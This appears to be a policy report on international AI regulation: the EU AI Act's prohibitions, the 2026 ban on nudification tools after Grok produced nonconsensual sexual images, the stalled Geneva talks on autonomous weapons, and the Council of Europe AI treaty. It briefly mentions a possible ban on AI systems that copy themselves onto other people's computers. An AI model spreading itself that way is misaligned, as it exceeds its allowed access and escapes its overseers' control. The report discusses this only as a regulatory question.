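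### What the Commission's guidelines settled

The Commission published its guidelines on 4 February 2025, two days after the first bans began to apply. They were not available in all the EU's official languages until 29 July, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

The guidelines did close some loopholes. An employer who uses software to read workers' emotions breaks the ban even if the supplier's contract forbids that use. A foreign company that offers a banned system to Europeans over the internet counts as putting it on the EU market. Laboratory research is exempt, but a town that tests face recognition on volunteers at a street carnival must follow the rules. The ban on social scoring also covers private companies, so an insurer may not use unrelated information about a customer's spending to set the price of life insurance.

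A regulator must still decide case by case whether two parts of life are "unrelated" or a penalty is "disproportionate". The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

While the Commission was drafting its guidelines, campaigners published an open letter on EDRi's website asking it to recognise that social scoring happens in welfare, employment, policing and migration. The guidelines include examples from several of these areas, such as software that rates how likely people in a refugee camp are to abscond. The campaigners also objected that the ban on predicting crime does not cover predictions about places. The Commission could not change that, because guidelines can only interpret the law. Police may still use software to decide which neighbourhoods to patrol, even if most of the residents belong to one ethnic minority.

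### The ban on "nudification"

Apps that turn an ordinary photograph into a realistic nude had been spreading for years. Early in 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's platform X, to make huge numbers of sexual images of other people, including children, without their consent. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) traces the EU's ban to an initiative by members of the European Parliament and describes the Grok scandal as the biggest source of public attention.

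The EU was already amending the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, a bill meant mainly to simplify and delay parts of the law, so legislators added the ban to it. According to a negotiating note from the Council of the EU (2026), negotiators had agreed by April to cover both adult images and child abuse material, and to word the bans narrowly to avoid covering harmless systems. The regulation is dated 8 July, and companies had until 2 December to comply. Unlike the ban on police cameras, this one didn't require any government to give up a tool of its own. The whole process took less than a year, whereas almost four years passed between the first proposal on police cameras and the day that ban began to apply.

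The ban on intimate images covers realistic images, video and audio that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts or the person engaged in sexually explicit activity, unless that person has given "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". It does not cover cartoons or physically impossible bodies. Brightening an existing nude photograph does not count as manipulation, but altering it to expose more of the body does.

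Developers and users face different tests. A developer breaks the ban in either of two cases:

- The system is intended to make such material.
- The system foreseeably and repeatedly produces it without significant technical changes, and the developer has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this and correct misuse.

A user breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material, so an accidental result does not count.

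A company that offers a general image generator breaks the ban if anyone can upload a classmate's photograph and get a nude with a simple request, regardless of its terms of use. If the company blocks such requests, watches for abuse and fixes the gaps people report, it can keep selling the product even though a determined user occasionally gets through. That user has still broken the ban. The Act normally exempts private individuals who use AI for purely personal reasons, but under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, criminal activity does not count as purely personal.

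Models that anyone can download were the hardest part. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based rights group, warned that making their developers liable for every possible misuse would cripple open research and leave the market to a few large companies. Köver explains that under the compromise, anyone who removes the safeguards from an open model becomes responsible for the altered version. This is fair to the original developer, but it does little for victims if whoever altered the model is anonymous.

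The new ban also took effect before its official guidance was ready. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), a Swedish news report, notes that the Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027. Until the final version appears, companies have to judge for themselves what counts as an adequate safeguard.

### Choices for anyone drafting a treaty

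Negotiators first have to decide whether to ban a technology or a purpose. San Francisco took the first approach in 2019 when it banned city departments from using face recognition, but it had to amend the rule months later because staff had phones that unlocked by recognising their owners' faces. Most of Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans purposes, which avoids that problem but makes violations harder to see, since the same camera can count passengers or identify dissidents. The Article 5 ban on collecting faces from the internet is a useful compromise because it forbids one specific method, and a database of billions of strangers' photographs is strong evidence that someone has used it.

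A ban can also depend on intent or on effect. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 forbids developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and an unequal outcome alone does not prove that intent. Few governments will admit to a bad intention, so a rule based on intent would be nearly useless against a state. The EU's ban on manipulation covers systems that have either the aim or the effect of distorting behaviour, but someone still has to show that significant harm is likely. The nudification ban has a more practical test, because an inspector can type in a request, look at the result and ask what safeguards exist. The same wording could work for a ban on AI systems that copy themselves onto other people's computers.

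Most of Article 5 of the EU AI Act binds both suppliers and users of AI systems. The ban on live biometric identification by police binds only users, because the same product has lawful uses. This makes sense inside the EU, where courts can restrain the police. In an autocratic state, the supplier may be the only party that outsiders can hold to account, so a treaty that bound only users would lose its best chance of enforcement.

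Exports are the largest gap. Article 5 covers systems that companies put on the EU market, that people use in the EU, or whose output is used there. It doesn't stop a European company from building a social scoring system and selling it only to a foreign government. Amnesty objected to this too. A treaty could close the gap by adding "or export" to the list of forbidden acts, though exporting countries would probably resist.

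Exceptions are the hardest choice, because those in Article 5 depend on independent judges. A treaty that includes autocratic states might do better with a narrower ban and no exceptions. For example, it could forbid police to use face recognition, live or on recordings, to find out who attended a peaceful protest. Police could still use it to search for an abducted child, and no government could use a terrorism exception to get around the ban. Russia and China would probably refuse to sign, but they could not cite missing children as their reason and would have to object to protecting peaceful protesters.

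### Which countries have followed the EU

Kazakhstan, which Freedom House rates Not Free, has borrowed heavily from Article 5. Its AI law took effect in January 2026 and bans manipulation, social scoring and several uses of biometric data, but it lets other Kazakh laws make exceptions. An autocratic government can evidently accept much of the EU's wording when it also controls the exceptions and the courts. Brazil's Senate approved a bill in December 2024 that would ban social scoring by public authorities and restrict live identification by police.

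Other democracies have not copied the list. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, regulates high-impact systems but prohibits no uses outright, and Japan's 2025 law contains no bans either. The United States has no federal equivalent, although Texas forbids its public bodies to use AI for social scoring. In January 2026 the British government announced plans to expand police use of live face recognition rather than restrict it, increasing the number of equipped vans in England and Wales from ten to fifty. A month earlier, it had promised to ban nudification tools.

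## Getting a ban adopted: the autonomous weapons talks

The European Union's lawmakers could pass Article 5 by majority vote, so no single government could block it. Diplomats in Geneva have spent thirteen years discussing weapons that choose their own targets, under a rule that gives every participating state a veto. In November 2026 they again failed to start treaty negotiations, although most of them wanted a treaty.

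### From expert meetings to a draft text

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its restrictions are in separate protocols on weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. The last protocol to ban a new type of weapon, adopted in 1995, outlaws blinding lasers. Governments agreed on it before armies had widely adopted such lasers, and campaigners want them to do the same for autonomous weapons.

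In 2013 the parties asked their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts, and experts met every year from 2014 to 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A formal Group of Governmental Experts, open to every party, took over in 2017. In 2019 it agreed on eleven non-binding guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons.

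In 2023 the parties gave the group three years to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This allowed diplomats to draft treaty provisions without calling the document a treaty. The Dutch chair kept revising a "rolling text". In September 2025, 42 countries declared the text a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 supported it, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

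The parties' own annual meeting in November 2025 did little to help. It lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus in September 2026. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the report as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls it "heavily watered-down" and blames Russia and the United States. He writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty.

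### The objections to autonomous weapons

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. Suppose a Ukrainian pilot picks out a tank, and his drone steers itself for the last few hundred metres because jamming has cut the radio link. The drone arguably falls outside the definition because the pilot selected the target. It would fall inside if the crew sent it to search ten square kilometres for anything that looked like a tank.

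International humanitarian law, the law of war, requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, to spare anyone who is surrendering and to call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive. Critics doubt that software can make these judgments. It can recognise a rifle, but the man carrying it may be a farmer guarding his animals. Defenders of the technology reply that frightened or exhausted soldiers also make mistakes, and that a well-tested machine might make fewer. They could turn out to be right, probably sooner for attacks on warships at sea than for attacks on people in a town.

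Better software would not answer the objection about accountability. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and a commander whose drone mistakes a wedding for a convoy may have had neither. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), says in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that the commander is still responsible, because "you cannot hold a machine accountable". She also considers it wrong in itself for an algorithm to make life-and-death decisions, however accurate it becomes, and test results won't change the mind of a government that disagrees with her on this.

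Autonomous weapons also raise human rights concerns outside war. Under human rights law, police may intentionally kill only when they cannot otherwise protect life. Rulers who want to fire on a crowd also need people willing to do it, and those people sometimes refuse, as Soviet special forces did when the leaders of the 1991 coup wanted them to storm the Russian parliament. Autonomous armed drones would remove that check. But the CCW covers only armed conflict, so even a strong protocol would leave police use of these weapons to other laws.

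### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

Most governments that want new rules favour a "two-tier" approach. The first tier would ban systems that nobody can use lawfully, for example because their operators cannot predict or control what they will attack. The second would regulate all other autonomous weapons by limiting their targets, the area they cover and how long they operate, and by requiring that a person can intervene. A swarm that hunts for fighters across a city would probably belong in the first tier, while a device on a tank that shoots down incoming rockets would belong in the second.

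The first tier adds little if it covers only weapons that are already illegal to use, so the ICRC would also ban every autonomous weapon that targets people. That rule is much clearer, since an inspector could ask what the software is designed to detect, but it would prohibit weapons that some supporters of a treaty may want to keep.

China made its own version of the distinction in a 2022 working paper, which proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. The paper defined these by five features, including that nobody can stop them once they have started. Few armies want a weapon they cannot switch off, so China would give up almost nothing under this ban.

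### The final week in Geneva

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked delegates by video to move towards a treaty with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026). Russia held up the first day in a dispute over observers' rights (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026).

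Governments wanted very different things:

- Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty within a year. About a dozen states supported that deadline.
- A clear majority backed a slower plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.
- The United States proposed five years of discussion about voluntary guidelines.
- Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons. Its delegates reportedly said they had no instructions to accept "negotiations" of any kind.

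By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* had put the number in favour at 98. According to the legal news site Jurist, that count includes states that were only open to a treaty.

China and Iran attracted less attention. Both had abstained on the UN General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024. The powers that NPR says had signalled reluctance before the talks include the United States, Russia and Israel, but not China or Iran. Even so, China and Iran may not have wanted a treaty, since under a consensus rule a doubtful government can stay quiet and let another one object.

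NATO members disagreed. Belgium wanted a treaty within a year, while the United States wanted no binding rules. Poland, Romania, Türkiye and the three Baltic states had abstained in the Assembly in 2024, and so had Ukraine, which is not in NATO. Ukraine relies on drones against a larger army and has good reason to fear a rule that it would follow and Russia would not.

The supporters of a treaty gave ground repeatedly on the last two days, as Løvold's account of the drafts shows.

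| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to "specify" and "codify" existing law |
| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
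| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" replaces "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions disappears |

Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" in the 2:00 draft. The United States had also weakened the text earlier, but because Russia held out longest, American delegates didn't have to veto anything. Treasury Secretary Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that same week to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The American government evidently preferred an unpublished understanding to a binding rule.

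### What the mandate requires

The expert group must "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028. It will draft the provisions and recommend whether they should become a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

The mandate leaves the most important questions open:

- whether the instrument will be legally binding
- whether it will prohibit any weapon
- how much human control it will require
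- what happens if the group cannot agree by the end of 2028

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, defended the result as a "significant step forward". It is a small step from the 2023 mandate, under which the group had to produce elements of an instrument. The group must now produce the instrument itself. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also praised the outcome but acknowledged that Guterres had hoped for a binding deal in 2026, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The ICRC said it regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

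If the experts finish a draft in 2028, the parties will still have to adopt it by consensus. Russia or the United States could block it at that point, even if it had not objected during the drafting.

### Consensus and voting compared

Suppose all 98 states in the campaign's count were parties to the CCW and voted for a treaty mandate, and the other 30 parties voted against it.

| Rule | What the mandate needs | Result |
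|---|---|---|
| Consensus | No objection from any of the 128 parties | Fails, as it would with a single objection |
| Two-thirds majority | 86 of 128 votes | Passes with 98, or 77% |
| Simple majority | 65 of 128 votes | Passes with 98 |

Consensus also gets harder to reach as more states join. If each of 128 governments independently had a 1% chance of objecting, the chance that none objected would be 0.99 to the power of 128, or about 28%. With a 2% chance each, it would be about 8%. Consensus bodies do better than this in practice because governments watch each other and many dislike objecting alone, though Russia has shown little discomfort at being isolated.

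Supporters of a treaty can get around a veto by taking it to the General Assembly, but a vote there cannot make the objecting governments join. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates sales of conventional weapons. Supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it five days later by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. China abstained but joined the treaty in 2020. The United States signed but never ratified it, and Russia has not joined.

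### How states voted from 2023 to 2026

The Assembly has also voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes before the full Assembly does. The figures show votes for, votes against and abstentions.

| Year | First Committee | General Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |
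| 2026 | 163 in favour | — |

The 2026 number comes from Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Total support has barely changed, and small rises and falls partly reflect which delegations were present for the vote. In 2024, for example, five states, including Botswana, Congo and Grenada, added their support between the committee vote and the final vote.

Some governments did change their votes. India voted against the 2023 resolution but abstained in 2024, while North Korea went from abstaining to voting against. The 2024 resolution went further than the first by setting up talks in New York that were open to every UN member. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine abstained in 2024 but not in 2023, according to the list in Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). Ukraine is at war with Russia,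 and the other five are close enough to fear an attack.

The biggest change came in 2025, when the United States, which had supported the first two resolutions, voted against the third, alongside Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) records the final result as 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions.

Both supporters and opponents of the resolution included democracies and autocracies. V-Dem counts 92 autocracies, but only 29 UN members voted against the resolution, abstained or didn't vote. Even if all 29 were autocracies, more than 50 others must have voted in favour. Pakistan, which V-Dem classes as an electoral autocracy, told the Geneva conference that the convention's credibility depended on what the conference decided. A government's position seems to depend more on whether it builds these weapons, or fears a neighbour that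 does, than on whether it is a democracy.

These large majorities have not produced a treaty because the resolutions never asked for negotiations to begin. The 2025 text urged the CCW's experts to finish their draft with a view to future negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Many supporters wanted to give the Geneva talks until the end of 2026. Now that those talks have failed, supporters have less reason to wait, but a government that votes for a general resolution may hesitate to start negotiations that the United States opposes.

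### A treaty without the major powers

Governments have twice gone outside the CCW to write a stronger treaty. In May 1996 its parties agreed only to restrict landmines. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited other governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban on antipersonnel mines, and 122 did. Norway used the same method for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, after the CCW's parties failed in November 2006 to open negotiations on a ban. Governments agreed on the text of a ban in May 2008.

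Each treaty took less than a year and a half. Both ban use, production, stockpiling and transfer, and require members to destroy their stocks. The organisers achieved this by inviting states that already wanted a ban and by allowing a two-thirds vote if talks stalled. During the 1997 negotiations the United States asked for an exception for mines in Korea, and the other states refused. Under a consensus rule, they would have had to accept the exception or abandon the treaty.

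Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel also stayed out of both treaties. Much the same countries would probably stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, and they include most of the largest developers of these weapons.

### Whether the earlier treaties changed outsiders' conduct

The political scientist Adam Bower argued in *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017) that the landmine treaty influenced even powerful states that rejected it. The United States has not used antipersonnel mines on a large scale since 1991, and in 2014 President Obama limited their use to Korea. It is hard to know how much of this restraint the treaty caused. The United States banned exports of such mines in 1992, five years before states signed the treaty in Ottawa, so some of the restraint came from the wider campaign against mines.

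The evidence on cluster munitions is better in one respect, because the stigma the treaty helped create made the weapons harder to sell even though neither the United States nor Saudi Arabia had joined it. Textron, the last American manufacturer, stopped making them in 2016 and said that the political climate made it hard to get approval for foreign sales. The Obama administration had just suspended deliveries to Saudi Arabia, which had used them in Yemen.

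War has since undone much of this. Russia has used cluster munitions and antipersonnel mines extensively in Ukraine. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and antipersonnel mines in 2024, although Ukraine belonged to the landmine treaty. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in 2025. Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland also withdrew from the landmine treaty because they wanted mines to defend themselves against Russia. Four of those five had abstained in the 2024 UN vote on autonomous weapons.

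The two treaties seem to have restrained states that had not joined them when the weapons were of limited military value to those states, but to have done little once a major war began. Autonomous weapons are a harder case because their military value is growing. They are also harder to stigmatise, because a journalist can photograph an unexploded bomblet, but the wreckage of a drone rarely shows whether a person or a program chose its target.

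A treaty outside the CCW could still be useful. It would give companies and banks in member states a clear rule about what they may build or finance, and it could include the ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which states are unlikely to accept in the Geneva talks. Its members would have to decide how to fight alongside allies that had not joined. The cluster munitions treaty allows such joint operations, and a country such as Belgium would need a similar clause to work with American forces.

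### Voluntary promises on military AI

Governments that dislike binding rules have offered declarations instead. These cover all military uses of AI, including logistics and intelligence as well as weapons.

| | Date | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM summit, The Hague | February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| US Political Declaration | Launched February 2023 | 58 by late 2024 | Yes | No |
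| REAIM summit, Seoul | September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| REAIM summit, A Coruña | February 2026 | 35 of the 85 attending | No | No |

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began as a Dutch and South Korean project. Their texts support human responsibility and compliance with international law but do not ban any weapon.

The US Political Declaration is more practical. Its endorsers promise to review new weapons for legality, test them for their intended uses, train the people who operate them and make it possible to shut down a system that behaves unexpectedly. An army that did all this would probably kill fewer civilians by accident. But each government judges its own compliance, and neither Russia nor China has endorsed the declaration.

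Supporters of this route argue that armies will adopt habits they helped design more readily than rules that diplomats impose on them. Many American allies endorsed the declaration within a year, which lends the argument some support. The route also depends on the sponsor's continued interest. The Netherlands proposed three days of informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva in 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, while Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that Washington joined Moscow in opposing the Assembly's work on the subject. Neither the United States nor China signed at A Coruña, so the voluntary route now lacks the same powers that would stay out of a treaty.

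## Turning principles into a binding treaty

Diplomats in Strasbourg finished a treaty on AI and human rights while experts in Geneva were still avoiding the word "treaty" for their draft on autonomous weapons. The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature on 5 September 2024. It is the first legally binding international treaty on AI. More than two years later, the EU was the only signatory known to have ratified it, and it was not in force.

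### Who negotiated it

According to the Council of Europe, its 46 members drafted the text with the EU and eleven non-member states: Canada, Japan, Mexico, the United States, the Holy See, Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Israel, Peru and Uruguay. China, India and Russia took no part. The Council had expelled Russia in March 2022, a few weeks before the drafting committee first met, for invading Ukraine.

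*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a study based on seven interviews, mostly with people who took part in the talks, reports that the United States and the European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, dominated them. The Americans had no vote, but the Europeans badly wanted their signature. The Commission slowed the talks until it had a mandate from EU governments, because it didn't want the treaty to conflict with the unfinished AI Act.

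Sixty-eight representatives of civil society, universities and industry could speak at the committee's plenary meetings. According to Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down international treaty* (2023), they could not attend the drafting sessions, which the United States had asked to hold in private. The governments did not want the public to know their positions.

### What the treaty requires

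| Part | What a government must do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Principles (Articles 7–13) | Protect dignity, equality and privacy; ensure transparency and accountability; promote reliability and safe innovation | "In a manner appropriate to its domestic legal system" |
| Remedies (14–15) | Document AI systems that could significantly affect rights, give people enough information to contest decisions, and let them complain | Only as far as existing international obligations require remedies |
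| Risk assessment (16) | Identify, reduce and monitor risks to rights throughout a system's life | Testing before first use only "where appropriate" |
| Bans (16) | "Assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on certain uses | Only for uses the government itself considers incompatible with rights, democracy or the rule of law |
| Oversight (26) | Set up or name an independent body with adequate powers and resources | Each government chooses the body |
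| Conference of the parties (23–24) | Report within two years, then periodically | Its recommendations do not bind anyone |

The remedies are the most useful part of the treaty for individuals. Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested after a false face match, would have benefited from a right to learn how the police had used the software and to complain to an authority with access to the records. The treaty requires governments to produce the information people need to use their existing human rights, but it creates no new ones.

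The clause on bans is much weaker. Under the text published by the Council of Europe (2024), a government has to assess the need for a ban only once it has decided that a use is incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and even then it may choose "other appropriate measures". A government that sees nothing wrong with scanning a protest therefore does not have to assess whether to ban the practice. The treaty has no list of prohibited uses like the one in the EU's AI Act.

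The conference of the parties will consist of government representatives, who can interpret the treaty, recommend changes and help settle disputes. No court enforces the treaty, and a state can leave on about three months' notice. The conference can restrict the participation of a country that the Council has expelled for serious violations, a rule that seems to have been written with Russia in mind.

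### How the text got weaker

A December 2023 draft (Council of Europe, 2023), published three months before the talks ended, shows how much changed in the final round. Much of its text was in square brackets, which mark wording that delegates had not yet agreed on.

| | Draft, December 2023 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Three options, two of which applied the treaty to all AI activities | Each state chooses how to deal with companies |
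| National security | Most options covered only "essential" interests, and only "if" the state's conduct complied with international law | Any national security interest, "with the understanding that" conduct complies |
| Bans | States must create mechanisms for a ban or moratorium | States must "assess the need" for one |
| Whistleblowers | A duty to protect them | Nothing |
| Repression | One option condemned its "documented and ongoing use" by "some States" | Opposes repressive uses without accusing any state |

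Negotiators argued longest over whether the treaty should cover companies. In 2023 the United States proposed that it cover only AI used by or for governments, unless a state chose to extend it to companies. Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain supported the proposal, and Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* reports that all five countries threatened not to sign a treaty that bound companies. The European Commission wanted the treaty to cover companies unless a state opted out.

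American officials took this position partly because Congress had passed no general AI law, so the Biden administration could promise to control federal agencies and their contractors but not the rest of the industry. Three technology industry groups also pressed Secretary of State Antony Blinken to reject binding duties for companies and warned against giving regulatory authority to an unelected European body, according to SIIA's *Tech Industry Coalition Urges Blinken to Resist Private Sector Carveouts*.

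The final Article 3 is closer to the American position, though stronger than the original proposal. Every party "shall address" the risks that private companies create. When it signs or ratifies, it must declare whether it will apply the treaty's main chapters to these companies or take "other appropriate measures", a phrase broad enough to include a voluntary code. It must also report on what it has done.

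In *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Council's Parliamentary Assembly, the Icelandic parliamentarian Ævarsdóttir (2024) called this an "à la carte" system and complained that the drafting group had settled it too late for the plenary to discuss it properly. She expected every Council member that ratified to choose full coverage. Norway has promised to do so, and the EU will apply the main chapters to companies through its AI Act, but Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures".

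### The national security exemption

The Europeans wanted a weaker treaty on national security than the Americans did. American officials argued for covering national security uses, partly so that a government such as China's could not join without accepting limits on its security services, according to Hoxtell's interviews. EU governments had insisted on excluding national security from the AI Act and gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the treaty. The Americans eventually accepted the exemption. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations* also attributes the exemption to the Commission's wish to match the AI Act. The account of American motives rests on a few interviews.

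Hoxtell credits civil society with the condition that exempt activities must still respect international law. That looks like a small victory, because the equivalent clauses in the December draft already stated the condition more firmly.

The exemption removes the duties to document a system, assess its risks and explain its decisions. It does not legalise abuses, since existing human rights law still applies to security services, but without those duties the people affected may never learn that they have grounds to complain.

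Georgia shows how a government could use the exemption. It signed the treaty on the day it opened for signature. In the following months, its police used face-recognition cameras to identify people at pro-European protests in Tbilisi and fine them for blocking roads. The treaty does not yet bind Georgia, and ordinary policing would fall within its scope. But according to the explanatory report, the treaty covers law enforcement only where national security is not at stake, and Georgia's government has accused protest organisers of working for foreign interests. It could use the same accusation to claim the exemption for its use of the cameras.

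A separate clause excludes national defence completely, so the treaty would do nothing about autonomous weapons either.

### What critics and negotiators said

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's privacy regulator, took part in the talks as a member of the EU delegation. On the day the final session began, the EDPS (2024) warned that the draft could prove a "missed opportunity". It objected to the draft's "largely declarative nature" and lack of red lines, which are also absent from the final text.

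Equinet (2024), a network of 48 equality bodies, regretted that negotiators had dropped safeguards agreed by the Council of Europe's earlier expert committee. It accepted that states need some exceptions for security, but wanted each one to be necessary, proportionate and based in law. Human rights law already applies essentially the same test to police cameras. The European network of national human rights institutions read out a statement of concern at the end of the session. The Council's *Meeting Report* (2024) records that the committee "took note" of the statement and sent the treaty text on for adoption.

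The committee's Swiss chair, Thomas Schneider, had opened the session by asking everyone for flexibility. He later argued that rules on AI had to be "binding yet flexible", with room for each country to fit them into its own law. Many EU governments agreed, because they preferred a loose treaty with many members to a strict one with few. The choice was easy for them because the AI Act would bind their companies whatever the treaty required.

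Their bargain now looks poor, because the United States got most of what it wanted on companies and signed, yet will probably never ratify. But the concession also helped win over Britain, Canada, Japan and Israel, and their ratifications could still justify it.

### One ratification out of five

The treaty needs five ratifications, including at least three by Council members. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. If the fifth ratification arrived on 10 January, the wait would end on 10 April and the treaty would take effect on 1 May.

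By late October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, according to the Dutch government's Treaty Database. Fifteen of the states are Council members, and the others are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Only the EU had ratified the treaty, at a Council of Europe meeting in Chișinău on 15 May 2026. To enter into force, the treaty still needed four more ratifications, at least three of them from Council members, since the EU is not one.

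The EU signed for its 27 countries. Of the other 19 Council of Europe members, only Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye had not signed. V-Dem classifies three of those four as autocracies, so even within Europe the treaty lacks some of the governments of most concern.

Ratification is slow partly because governments change their own laws first. Switzerland decided in February 2025 to ratify, but planned to have draft legislation ready for consultation only by the end of 2026. Britain signed on the first day but has not ratified. Its ministers now say they want an international agreement before they introduce an AI law, although they could start with this treaty.

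The United States signed the treaty under President Biden, but Hoxtell considers ratification under President Trump "highly unlikely". It has looked even less likely since January 2026, when Trump ordered the United States to leave the Venice Commission, the Council's advisory body on constitutional law. The United States remains a signatory, but the Senate would have to approve the treaty by a two-thirds majority before Trump or a successor could ratify it.

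### Whether outsiders will join later

The main advantage of negotiating among like-minded states is that they can agree on stronger human rights language. The treaty has human rights in its title and opposes "arbitrary or unlawful surveillance" in its preamble, whereas the G20's ministers would not use the phrase "human rights" at Chapel Hill. The disadvantage is that the treaty does not bind China or Russia. Supporters reply that outsiders may join later or copy the standards, pointing to two earlier Council treaties. Jan Kleijssen, a former Council director who had pushed for a stronger AI treaty, said that both had become "effective global benchmarks".

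| | Data protection | Cybercrime | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened for signature | January 1981 | November 2001 | September 2024 |
| In force | October 1985 | July 2004 | Not yet |
| First party outside Europe | Uruguay, 2013 | United States, 2006 | None |
| Parties | 55 | About 80 | None until it takes effect; the EU has ratified |
| Practical benefit of joining | May help a country to receive personal data from the EU | Faster access to evidence held abroad | A seat at the conference |

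A slow start is normal. The cybercrime treaty also needed five ratifications and took 31 months to come into force. To match that, the AI treaty would need its remaining four ratifications by the end of December 2026.

The cybercrime treaty spread well beyond Europe, to countries such as Brazil, Nigeria and the Philippines, because it helps police get evidence from abroad. The data protection treaty offered less and attracted only eight countries from outside Europe in more than forty years. The AI treaty offers little beyond advice, training and some influence over how the conference works, so it will probably spread more like the data protection treaty.

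China has joined neither the cybercrime treaty nor the data protection treaty. Russia stayed out of the first but ratified the second in 2013, while it was still a Council member. Moscow's police still used face recognition to catch Nikolay Glukhin six years later. Morocco, which V-Dem classes as a closed autocracy, joined both treaties from outside the Council. In 2020 Amnesty International reported that someone had recently used Pegasus spyware against the Moroccan journalist Omar Radi. The government denied involvement. The data protection treaty allows exceptions for state security, so even a full member has considerable room to conduct repressive surveillance.

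Joining the AI treaty is also harder than Hoxtell's phrase "universally open" suggests. A country that did not help write it needs an invitation, to which every existing party must consent. Any single party could therefore block China, but also Brazil or Ghana, both of which have shown interest in the Council's work on AI.

Governments copy European rules without joining any treaty, but they tend to leave out the parts that would restrain them. China's 2021 privacy law treats companies much as the EU's does, but it allows police cameras wherever public security requires them. Tanzania's 2015 cybercrime law punishes hacking, as the Council of Europe's cybercrime treaty requires, but it also makes publishing false information a crime. A government that copied the Council's AI treaty would have little to leave out, because it already exempts national security and bans no uses of AI.

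### Adding a ban later

The treaty's preamble allows for further agreements on specific issues, so willing states could add a separate protocol. The EDPS pointed to a Council precedent. In April 1997, two months after scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep, the Council opened a general treaty on medicine and human rights. Nine months later it opened a protocol banning the cloning of human beings.

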